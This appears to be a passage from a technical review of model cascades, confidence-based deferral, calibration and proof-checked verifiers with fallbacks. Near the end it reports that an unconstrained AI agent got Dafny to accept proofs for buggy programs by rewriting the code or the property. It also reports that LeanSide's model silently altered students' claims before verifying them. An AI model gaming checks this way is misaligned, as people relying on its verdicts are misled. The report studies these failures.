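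A threshold is as good as the optimal rule if q₁ and q₁ − q₂ rank the inputs in the same order. This happens when the second model is equally reliable on every input, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order. Chow's classic rule for when a classifier should decline to answer comes from the special case where the second model is always right.

### Where a confidence threshold goes wrong

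Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three conditions under which the two rankings can come apart, and they tested each on image classifiers.

One is a specialist second model. They trained a small network on all the classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection with 119 classes of dog, and a larger second network on all the dog photos but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100 percent, a threshold on the first network's confidence did about as well as a rule that compared both networks' confidence. At 4 or 2 percent, the threshold did clearly worse, because it handed over difficult photos of other things to a network trained mostly on dog photos. The comparison rule could hand over mainly dogs, but it has to run the second network on every photo, so it saves no computation.

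Label noise causes a different kind of wasted handover. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. The first model then had low confidence on images from those classes, so a cascade with a confidence threshold sent them to the second model. The second model did no better, because it had learned from the same random labels.

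The third condition is distribution shift. In this test, some classes had 500 training images each and the rest had 50, while the test set had equal numbers of each class. The larger network did better on the rare classes. The smaller network's confidence reflected the training data, so it poorly predicted where the larger network would help.

A learned deferral rule can avoid some of these mistakes without running the second model. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a very small network to predict, from the first model's output probabilities, whether the second model would be right where the first was wrong. This rule did better than a confidence threshold in all three settings. But it needs labeled examples on which both models have been run, and it can overfit them. When the dog specialist had been trained on 8 percent of the other photos, its errors were harder to predict, and a learned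 rule that did well on its own training data failed on new photos.

### Applying the rule to a fallback hybrid

A fallback hybrid is usually built for accuracy, so k can be set to zero. It is then optimal to use whichever system is more likely to be right. On an uncovered input the precise system has no answer, so q₁ is 0 and handing over can't reduce accuracy. On covered inputs the hybrid always keeps the precise system's answer, which is optimal only if that answer is at least as likely to be right as the general model's on every covered input.

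That is a much stricter condition than the one for a positive gain, which compares the two systems' average accuracy over all covered inputs. Suppose a parser answers 800 of 1,000 questions:

| Covered questions | Number | Parser | General model | Effect of keeping the parser's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 600 | 98% | 94% | 24 more correct |
| Long | 200 | 90% | 95% | 10 fewer correct |

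The hybrid gains 14 correct answers, or 1.4 percentage points, but would gain 2.4 points if it sent the long questions to the general model. Comparing the parser's precision of 96 percent with the general model's 94.25 percent on the same questions does not reveal this 1-point difference.

On a test set with one right answer per question, the condition means that the general model never gets a covered input right when the precise system gets it wrong. NQG did not meet it on Spider, where T5 was right on all four questions that NQG answered wrongly. Few real systems will meet the condition exactly. A designer with enough labeled examples could still look for kinds of input on which the precise system does worse and send those to the general model. This carries the same risk of overfitting as any other learned rule.

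### Answering questions from an unfamiliar source

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80 percent of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. A threshold can work without calibration as long as right answers score higher than wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

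Calibration becomes important when the inputs come from several sources. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained the language model BERT to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset, then tested it on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets. At a confidence of 0.6, BERT was right about 80 percent of the time on SQuAD but only about 45 percent of the time on the unfamiliar questions. A single threshold therefore let through too many wrong answers from the unfamiliar source. When all the questions came from one source, familiar or not, the threshold worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

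Kamath and colleagues trained a second, simple model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT was right. Abstaining on every unfamiliar question would have been too cautious, because BERT got 40 to 48 percent right on four of the five other datasets. The calibrator's inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and one other dataset, which was never the one used in the test. The table shows the percentage of questions each method could answer at a required accuracy.

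| Method | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on BERT's probability | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Perfect separation of right and wrong answers | 74.9 | 66.6 |

Training the calibrator on one kind of shift helped it handle another, but it achieved less than half of the possible improvement at 90 percent accuracy. It helped most when the two unfamiliar datasets were similar, such as when both used snippets from web pages.

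*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fits a calibrator on one set of trivia questions and uses it on another without refitting, and states that the calibration has no statistical guarantee after such a change. Training a language model to abstain may not solve this problem either. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that most of the apparent benefit of such training comes from better answers rather than better decisions about when to answer.

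*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a more severe failure in models for geospatial images. On clean images, confidence helped identify which predictions were right. As simulated cloud, blur and similar damage grew worse, the benefit of dropping the least confident 10 percent of predictions shrank to zero. For the most overconfident models, the dropped predictions ended up more accurate than the ones that remained.

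### A cascade on damaged images

These studies of selective answering have no second model. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested a full cascade. They trained a small image classifier and a larger one, ResNet-18, on clean photos from CIFAR-100 and the easier, ten-class CIFAR-10. They then fine-tuned the small model to be confident on images it classified correctly and to spread its probability evenly over the classes on images it got wrong. In every test, the cascade kept the small model's answer if that model's highest class probability was at least 0.7.

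On clean CIFAR-10, the cascade's accuracy was 0.922, compared with 0.941 for the large model and 0.752 for the original small one. The cascade handed 50.5 percent of the images to the large model. By the gain formula, the small model was about 4 points less accurate than the large one on the images it kept. On clean CIFAR-100, the cascade scored 0.744 and the large model 0.771.

Mitra and colleagues then damaged the test images. In some tests, they applied a single type of damage, such as noise, blur or snow, at one of five levels. In others, they used sequences of 30 frames in which the damage built up gradually.

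| Test | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 handed over | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.922 | 50.5% | 0.744 | 78.7% |
| Weather effects, five levels | 0.75–0.90 | – | 0.42–0.68 | – |
| Noise, five levels | 0.38–0.58 | – | 0.10–0.46 | – |
| Gradual damage | 0.80–0.85 | 34–39% | 0.51–0.59 | 59–62% |

To separate bad routing from bad models, Mitra and colleagues scored the quality of deferral on a scale where 0 is as good as handing over images at random and 1 is ideal. On CIFAR-10, noise cut this score from 0.686 to about 0.35. The large model was still useful, with an accuracy of 0.84 at the lowest noise level against 0.67 for the small one. But the small model's confidence no longer indicated which images to hand over, and they estimate that better routing could have recovered about 19 points of accuracy.

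On CIFAR-100, better routing could not have prevented the worst losses, because severe noise reduced both models to an accuracy of about 0.10 or less.

Gradual damage caused a less obvious problem. As the images became harder, the cascade should have handed over more of them, but the small model became more confident, so it handed over fewer. Predictions also changed less from frame to frame. Someone who monitored only prediction stability and use of the large model would have missed the drop in accuracy, which was 7 to 12 points on CIFAR-10.

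Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. Even at the lowest noise level, the cascade's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is no higher than about 0.58, which is below that of either model alone. A cascade that handed over images at random would have scored between the two models, and a deferral score of 0.35 implies better routing than random. The CIFAR-100 cascade also reportedly produced a tenth of the large model's emissions, although it ran the large model on 79 percent of the images. The fall in handovers under gradual damage doesn't depend on these figures, but the 19-point estimate and the energy savings need confirmation.

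### Language models that rate their own answers

A simple way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for one. Burleigh (2026) tested this at the education company Khan Academy in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*. The models read conversations between high-school students and a chatbot and judged whether each student had shown a particular understanding of the mathematics. The small model in each pair also stated the probability that its judgment was right. Three human experts had rated each of the 2,100 decisions. The paper measures agreement with their majority view using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

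| Small and large model | AUROC of confidence | Handed over | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model alone | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 7% | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 47% | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.678 | 13% | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

The Gemini pair was the only one with a statistically clear loss. Flash-Lite used only three different confidence values, all close to 100 percent, so no threshold could pick out its mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano was less confident than it should have been, which did little harm to accuracy but sent almost half of the decisions to the larger model.

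Haiku's confidence worked well mainly where the experts agreed, with an AUROC of 0.876 on those decisions and 0.620 on the tenth of decisions where they were split. This resembles the label-noise condition, since a low score on a split decision may mean that the question has no clear answer, which a larger model can't fix. Opus still helped overall on the decisions Haiku handed over, raising kappa from 0.211 to 0.471.

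Very small models may give no useful confidence signal. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models with up to about a billion parameters on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, the models gave almost all the probability to each word they wrote, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Asking a model the same question several times revealed uncertainty that its confidence in a single answer did not show. In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose D with complete confidence, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. This disagreement triggered a handover to a larger model, which correctly answered B. The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Gemma3-1B gave consistent wrong answers, so the cascade rarely handed over, and its accuracy fell by 3 points on average.

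Mudgal reports average improvements of up to 26 points over the small model for other pairs, but this doesn't show whether the cascade beat the larger model. Each test also had only 20 to 50 questions, and the same small model's score on one dataset was 70 percent in one comparison and 40 percent in another.

### When both models find the same questions hard

A score can separate the first model's right answers from its wrong ones and still be a poor reason to hand over. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give a formula that shows why. If a cascade hands over a share d of its questions, and the models' overall error rates are e₁ and e₂, then:

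cascade error = (1 − d)·e₁ + d·e₂ + d·(extra₂ − extra₁)

The first two terms give the error rate if the cascade picked questions to hand over at random. Extra₁ is how much higher the first model's error rate is on the handed-over questions than on all questions, and extra₂ is the same for the second model. (Zellinger and Thomson write the last term as a difference of two covariances, which is equivalent.)

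Suppose that e₁ is 40 percent, e₂ is 20 percent and the cascade hands over 30 percent of the questions. Choosing those questions at random would give an error rate of 34 percent. If the first model is wrong on 80 percent of the handed-over questions, extra₁ is 40 points. If those questions are no harder than usual for the second model, the cascade's error rate is 22 percent. If the second model is wrong on 40 percent of them, extra₂ is 20 points and the error rate is 28 percent. The improvement over random selection is then 6 points instead of 12, although the first model's confidence is equally informative in both cases.

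Zellinger and Thomson treat the second model's term as negligible in practice, but *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) suggests that it can matter. Bouchard simulated confidence scores that all had an AUROC of 0.90 for the first model's answers but varied in how much they reflected difficulty shared by all the models. On a set of mathematics problems, handing over on low confidence did 3.9 points better than handing over at random when the score reflected only the first model's own correctness, but 1.1 points worse when it reflected mostly shared difficulty.

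Bouchard tested two-model cascades with real scores, using eight language models, five benchmarks and nine kinds of score. The cascades were still 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing three or more models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

Bouchard's results also support learning to predict the difference in performance between the models, as Jitkrittum and colleagues proposed for images. Two of the scores were based on the text of the question and the first model's response. One predicted whether the first model was right, and the other how much better the next model would do. The second score raised the cascade's advantage by 1.3 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks and made almost no difference on the fifth.

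Handing cases over can make a cascade less accurate than a strong first model alone. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with the most accurate of several models for detecting false statements in generated text. For some types of error, accuracy was highest when the first model handed over the 20 to 30 percent of cases where its confidence was lowest. For one type, every tested rate of handover lowered accuracy, apparently because the other models were worse than the first on the cases they received.

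### Choosing a threshold and pricing mistakes

A user can't tell from a threshold of 0.7 how many mistakes to expect. In *Conformal Cascade*, Dou, Lian and Li (2026) replace it with a rule based on a chosen error limit. They ask the small model the same multiple-choice question 16 times and count its answers. They use a set of questions with known answers to work out how often an answer must appear to pass, so that the right answer passes at least, say, 90 percent of the time. The cascade keeps the small model's answer only if exactly one option passes.

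Suppose the 16 answers are ten As, four Bs, one C and one D. If an option needs half of the votes to pass, only A passes and the cascade returns it. If an option needs a fifth of the votes, both A and B pass and the question goes to the larger model.

If each model has at most a 10 percent chance of leaving the right answer out of its plausible set, the chance that a two-model cascade commits to a single wrong answer is at most 20 percent. In tests with Llama models on eight benchmarks, the plausible set omitted the right answer between 0 and 13 percent of the time, and the rate exceeded 10 percent on only two benchmarks. On two of the hardest benchmarks, the small model never narrowed its answers to one option, so every question went to the larger model.

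The method makes the error limit explicit, but the guarantee holds only if new questions resemble those used to set the cutoff. Dou and colleagues note that a shift in the inputs requires recalibration.

Whether a cascade is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. Zellinger and Thomson compared cascades with their larger model, Qwen3 235B, running alone on hard mathematics problems. When they ignored waiting time, Qwen3 alone was usually the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.10. When they priced waiting at $30 an hour, this threshold rose to $10. Model prices have changed since 2025, but saving a few cents per question still can't make up for even a small loss of accuracy when mistakes are expensive.

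The exception was the cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as its first model, which remained the better choice even when a mistake cost $10,000. At that price, a single extra mistake in the 250 test questions would have outweighed all the savings, so the cascade must have made no more mistakes than Qwen3 alone. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but better at detecting its own mistakes, and it made the better first model. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated, because Zellinger and Thomson also used it to grade the answers.

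### Low confidence compared with a failed parse

The most important difference between these cascades and a grammar or solver is how they respond when the data shift. NQG abstains when a parse fails, without relying on a confidence score that could become too high. Its coverage on GeoQuery fell from 80 to 44 percent when the test questions combined familiar parts in new ways. In the CIFAR-10 cascade, gradual damage to the images raised the share that the small model kept from 49.5 percent to between 61 and 66 percent, even as its answers became less reliable.

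This way of abstaining is older than neural question answering. Kamath and colleagues point to SHRDLU, a 1972 program that recognized sentences it could not parse, and QUALM, a 1977 program that declined to answer if it found no chain of reasoning to support an answer.

A confidence threshold is easier to adjust than a grammar. A designer can raise the threshold when mistakes become more serious, lower it when computation becomes more expensive, or train a new calibrator on a few thousand examples.

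Both signals can miss a mistake. A small language model can repeat the same wrong answer five times, which gives no warning of the error. The faulty formulas that lowered Logic-LM's score on PrOntoQA by 15.6 points also gave no warning.

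## Verifiers that decline to answer, and what a fallback does to their reliability

Most of the benchmarks so far give zero points for both a missing answer and a wrong one, so adding a fallback can't lower the score. For people who check programs, proofs or company policies, a wrong answer is often worse than none. If a verifier approves a faulty program, someone may release it, but if it returns no answer, someone can review the program by hand. Such a verifier may be more useful without a fallback.

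### Judging a program only with a proof

Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, describes a system that judges ordinary Python programs and gives a verdict only when it has a machine-checked proof. One of his examples is a function that should add 1 to every number in a list and return the average. The property to prove is that the result equals the original average plus 1. An AI agent works in four stages:

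1. It reads the documentation and writes down what the library functions do and which inputs the program allows, in this case any non-empty list.
2. It translates the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Each line of the translation must either quote its Python source or carry a tag saying that it has none.
3. It translates the property.
4. It searches for a proof, which Dafny checks. The agent can add intermediate steps but can't change the program, the assumptions or the property.

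The agent has to settle its assumptions before it sees the property, so it can't choose them to make the proof easier. While it translates the program, it gets feedback on syntax and types but not on whether a proof would succeed.

To reject a program, the system has to prove that the program violates the property on some allowed input. A failed attempt to prove the program correct doesn't count as evidence of a bug. Suppose the programmer had added 1 to the total instead of to each number. For the list [0, 0], the function would return 1/2 instead of 1. The agent would propose this list, and Dafny would check a proof that the program fails on it. If the system can prove neither correctness nor a violation, it abstains.

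Lahiri tested the system on 103 small functions, each in a correct and a buggy version, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent. His counts imply these results:

| Result | Correct programs | Buggy programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 71 | 47 | 118 |
| Wrong verdict | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| No verdict | 26 | 52 | 78 |

The system had 62 percent coverage and 92 percent precision. Two-thirds of its abstentions were on buggy programs. Among programs that import modules or use unusual built-in functions, it proved only three of the nine correct ones and refuted only one of the nine buggy ones.

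The wrong verdicts came mostly from assumptions about inputs. The system rejected six correct programs, each time because it had found a real violation on an input that the documentation failed to exclude. For example, a function that computes powers of 2 modulo p violated its property when p was negative. Some of the proofs for buggy programs assumed too much, such as that a list contained only whole numbers when the bug appears with fractions. In one case, the agent had defined Python's `max` by copying the buggy program's loop, so the definition contained the same bug.

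For comparison, Lahiri asked a language model to judge the programs without a proof. It answered all 206 cases and got 58 wrong, for a precision of 72 percent. It rejected 56 of the 103 correct programs but accepted only two of the buggy ones. As a result, 47 of its 49 approvals were right, compared with only 64 percent of its rejections.

### Checkers that turn away correct work

Strict checking can also reject a lot of good work. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks undergraduates' linear algebra proofs. Language models split each proof into single claims, translate them into the formal language Lean and try to prove them. The tool then translates the Lean statements back into English so that students can see how it interpreted their claims.

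In 23 study sessions, students submitted 137 proofs, of which 56 were fully correct. LeanSide rarely accepted a faulty or incomplete proof, but it marked 11 of the 56 correct ones as containing an error and another four as incomplete. It wrongly rejected only 4 percent of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully, but proofs averaged about eight steps, so even this low rate affected many proofs.

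Many of these rejections were failed proof searches. To respond quickly, LeanSide uses fast models supported by a library of lemmas that Guo and colleagues built around the expected solutions. The prover may therefore fail to prove a valid step in an unusual proof. LeanSide then shows an error message, whereas a system like Lahiri's would abstain. Students often recognized these false alarms by checking the step themselves, which is harder for someone who doesn't know the mathematics well.

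Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) approve even less. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, first version November 2025) describes this public service, which checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. Language models turn the policy into logical rules in advance, and experts can correct the rules before use. For each new answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. ARc approves the answer only if the translations agree and a solver finds that the conclusion follows from the policy and premises.

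In one example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot replies that this isn't enough. That is true at the usual senior price of $35.75, but the policy also lets visitors buy discounted credits, which can bring the price down to $35.34. ARc doesn't approve the reply and returns one scenario in which the visitor can enter and one in which they can't. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted the reply.

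An and colleagues report that ARc is 99.4 percent sound, but they define soundness as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100 percent. In their test, ARc made 1,689 decisions and approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong. Its precision was 94.4 percent, and its recall was 14.9 percent because it approved 169 of 1,131 correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning at length without a solver, had 92.7 percent precision and 55.0 percent recall.

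### When answering beats silence

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs k and silence is worth 0. If a fallback has accuracy a on the uncovered inputs, the expected value of each of its answers is:

a − k·(1 − a)

This is positive when:

a/(1 − a) > k

The left side is the number of right answers for each wrong one. The precise system's coverage and precision don't appear in the condition, because the fallback answers only when that system abstains.

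| Fallback accuracy on uncovered inputs | A fallback helps if k is below |
|---|---|
| 26% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

T5 was right on about 26 percent of the long GeoQuery questions that the grammar couldn't parse, so using its answers is better than abstaining only if the penalty for a wrong answer, k, is at most about a third of the credit for a right one. The benchmark sets k to 0, which is why the fallback looked so useful there.

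Lahiri's language-model judge would be a better fallback. He doesn't report its accuracy on the 78 programs that his system left undecided. If its accuracy on correct programs and on buggy programs were the same there as overall, it would get about 63 right and 15 wrong (81 percent accuracy), and the fallback would help if k were below about 4.2. In the worst case that his totals allow, it would get 50 right and 28 wrong, and k would have to be below about 1.8.

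Bugs may be rarer in ordinary code than in this test, where half of the programs had a bug. If one program in ten were buggy and the judge's error rates stayed the same, it would be right about roughly 55 percent of the undecided programs, because it rejects so many correct ones. A fallback would then help only if k were below about 1.2.

A fallback can also abstain. If the hybrid used only the judge's approvals, it would gain about 12 right verdicts and one wrong one in Lahiri's test. The approvals would be worth using even at k = 10, when the judge's rejections would do more harm than good. A designer may want a higher k for approvals, since approving a buggy program usually does more damage than rejecting a correct one.

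The same reasoning applies to ARc. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged every answer that ARc declined to approve. Sonnet approved 622 correct answers in the test, so it would add at least 453 to ARc's 169. It would also add between 39 and 49 wrong approvals. That is at least nine correct approvals for each wrong one, so the fallback would be worthwhile for any operator with k below 9. But total wrong approvals would rise from 10 to between 49 and 59, and soundness would fall to about 97 percent, below Amazon's target of 99 percent.

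Amazon's settings suggest a high k. With a single translation instead of three, ARc approved 317 correct and 27 wrong answers. Requiring all three to agree removed 148 correct approvals and 17 wrong ones. That is sensible only if k is above about 8.7. An and colleagues point out that a chatbot handles thousands of conversations, so a false promise about a refund or an interest rate can do widespread harm.

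When ARc declines to approve an answer, a language model can use the solver's feedback to revise and resubmit it, as an alternative to an unverified fallback. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent. Every approved answer still has to pass the check, but repeated attempts give a wrong answer more chances to pass. An and colleagues tested this risk on 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the source documents. After up to ten revisions, ARc approved an answer to one of them, a panel of language-model judges approved answers to nine, and three other judging methods approved answers to all 14.

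Improving the rules can also reduce abstentions. After experts spent several hours correcting ARc's version of an airline's refund policy, the number of correct answers ARc approved rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and its wrong approvals fell from two to zero. But the test was small, and only about a third of its cases were kept out of the correction process.

### Silence, an unmarked fallback or a marked one

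A designer with a fallback can leave it unused, return its answers as if they were verified, or return them with a warning. The table compares these policies on Lahiri's 206 programs, using the estimate that the judge gives 63 right verdicts and 15 wrong ones. Each figure is the number of right verdicts minus k times the number of wrong ones.

| k | No fallback | Unmarked fallback | Marked fallback, if users heed the marks |
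|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 118 | 181 | 181 |
| 1 | 108 | 156 | 156 |
| 5 | 68 | 56 | 68 |
| 10 | 18 | −69 | 18 |

At k = 10, an unmarked fallback turns a slightly useful system into a harmful one. Users can't tell which verdicts have a proof, so they have to trust all of them or none. If the system marks the unverified verdicts, users who need to avoid mistakes can ignore them, and others can still use them. A marked fallback is therefore at least as good as an unmarked one or no fallback for users who know roughly how accurate the fallback is and act on the marks. For users who ignore the marks, it is the same as an unmarked fallback.

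An early system of this kind answered questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to translate questions into database queries. If a query returned nothing, the system gave GPT-3's answer after the words "GPT-3 guesses that". Otherwise, it gave the result and showed how it had interpreted the question. A user who asked where the story of "A Bronx Tale" takes place could see that the answer was a filming location, reject it and get GPT-3's guess instead.

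The parser correctly answered 75.6 percent of 454 development questions, and GPT-3 answered the rest. GPT-3's answers were complete for 15.2 percent of all questions, incomplete for 5.5 percent and wrong for 3.7 percent. When GPT-3 answered every question without the parser, it was wrong on 7.1 percent. If incomplete answers count as neither right nor wrong, the fallback answers were worth having for k below about 4. If incomplete answers count as wrong, the limit falls to about 1.7.

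These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they are optimistic. The 24.4 percent includes questions the parser answered wrongly as well as those it didn't answer. Xu and colleagues' totals therefore hold only if the user notices every parser mistake and asks for a guess. A user who trusted all the unmarked answers would have accepted some wrong ones.

Raza and Milic-Frayling apply a stricter test before marking an answer as verified in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*. Their system translates a logic puzzle into formulas, as Logic-LM does. For each rule, it then has the language model generate one situation that the rule allows and one that it forbids. In one puzzle, Stacy doesn't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. The model generates a situation in which both repair televisions, which the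 rule should forbid. If the formula allows it, the translation is wrong.

An answer counts as verified only if every formula passes. Otherwise, the system returns its best unverified answer, using chain-of-thought if no formulas run. The table shows results with GPT-4, in percent except for the last column. The accuracy of unverified answers is calculated from the published totals.

| Dataset | Verified | Accuracy when verified | Accuracy when unverified | Unverified answers help if k is below |
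|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | 21.7 | 94.0 | 65 | 1.9 |
| FOLIO | 25.0 | 98.0 | 75 | 3.0 |
| LogicalDeduction | 43.7 | 100 | 82 | 4.5 |
| ProofWriter | 75.2 | 98.7 | 96 | 23 |
| PrOntoQA | 66.0 | 100 | 100 | no limit |

Raza and Milic-Frayling attribute the few mistakes among verified answers to errors in the datasets. Verification was most informative on the law school questions in AR-LSAT, where verified answers were far more accurate than unverified ones. On PrOntoQA the two groups were equally accurate, and a user who discarded the unverified answers would have lost a third of all correct answers.

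LeanSide offers some evidence on whether people use such marks well, although it marks steps in students' own proofs rather than answers from a fallback. Students' confidence rose once they had checked that the tool's English version of each step matched what they meant, not as soon as they saw that their proof had passed. They recognized 83 percent of the steps that the tool had misrepresented.

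However, students sometimes missed mistakes in steps marked green. If a student left out a matrix transpose, for example, the Lean statement wouldn't compile, and the language model sometimes repaired it without being asked. LeanSide then verified the repaired step. In three cases, students didn't notice that the tool had changed their claim, usually because the step was green and they were busy with error messages elsewhere. Everyday users may miss more of these changes, because the researchers had asked these students to check every translation.

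### What a certificate covers

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that only a sound checker, one that never accepts an answer that breaks the rules, can certify an answer. A neural network's accuracy is an average over many inputs, so it doesn't establish whether a particular output is right. The network can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and if it checks its own work, it may repeat the mistake.

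Kong and colleagues' main example is Sudoku, where checking a completed grid is much easier than finding one. The neural solver AKOrN solved 89.5 percent of puzzles that had fewer starting digits than most of its training puzzles, even after generating 4,096 candidate solutions for each and voting among them. Kong and colleagues would have a program check the network's grid and call an exact solver if the grid is wrong. Every output would then be valid. The fallback doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the exact solver is as reliable as the checker.

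Better neural networks may make certificates less necessary, though they don't refute this argument. A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time still can't certify an individual answer, but by the cost condition its answers are worth having for any k below 999. Kong and colleagues limit their claim to problems where the rules are strict, checking takes little compute and violations are harmful. For those problems, they ask researchers to record whether each output was verified by a checker, produced by a symbolic fallback or left uncertified.

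Sudoku's rules are easy to state exactly, but a problem posed in ordinary language must first be translated into formulas. The certificate applies only to the translation, which may be wrong, as some of Logic-LM's were. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) proposes catching such errors with a language model trained to score how well a formula matches the original text, so that part of the check is again statistical.

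One of Lahiri's experiments shows that a valid proof can mislead. He gave an agent access to Dafny but removed the separate stages and the restrictions on what it could change. Dafny accepted the agent's proofs for 98 percent of the correct programs and 98 percent of the buggy ones. In most of the false proofs, the agent had rewritten the code, and in most of the others it had restated the property using its own functions. Dafny had checked the proofs correctly, but they were about different programs or properties from the ones the agent was given.

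Even with the stages in place, reliability depended on the model doing the translation. When Lahiri replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with the weaker GPT-5 mini, the system produced proofs for 56 correct programs and 38 buggy ones. Its precision on proofs fell from 94 to 60 percent, although the proof checker was the same.

Checking samples of the translations can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to test whether the diagnoses in an AI-written X-ray report follow from the findings in the same report. Experts checked 100 of the translations into logic and found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

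Removing the unsupported diagnoses made the reports more precise but also removed some correct diagnoses. For the medical model MedGemma-27B, precision rose by 17.8 percentage points on one dataset and recall fell by 3.3. On another, precision rose by only 0.2 points and recall fell by 6.0. The solver checks diagnoses only against the written findings. If the model misreads the X-ray, a wrong diagnosis can follow logically from a wrong finding and pass. A radiologist therefore still has to compare the findings with the image.
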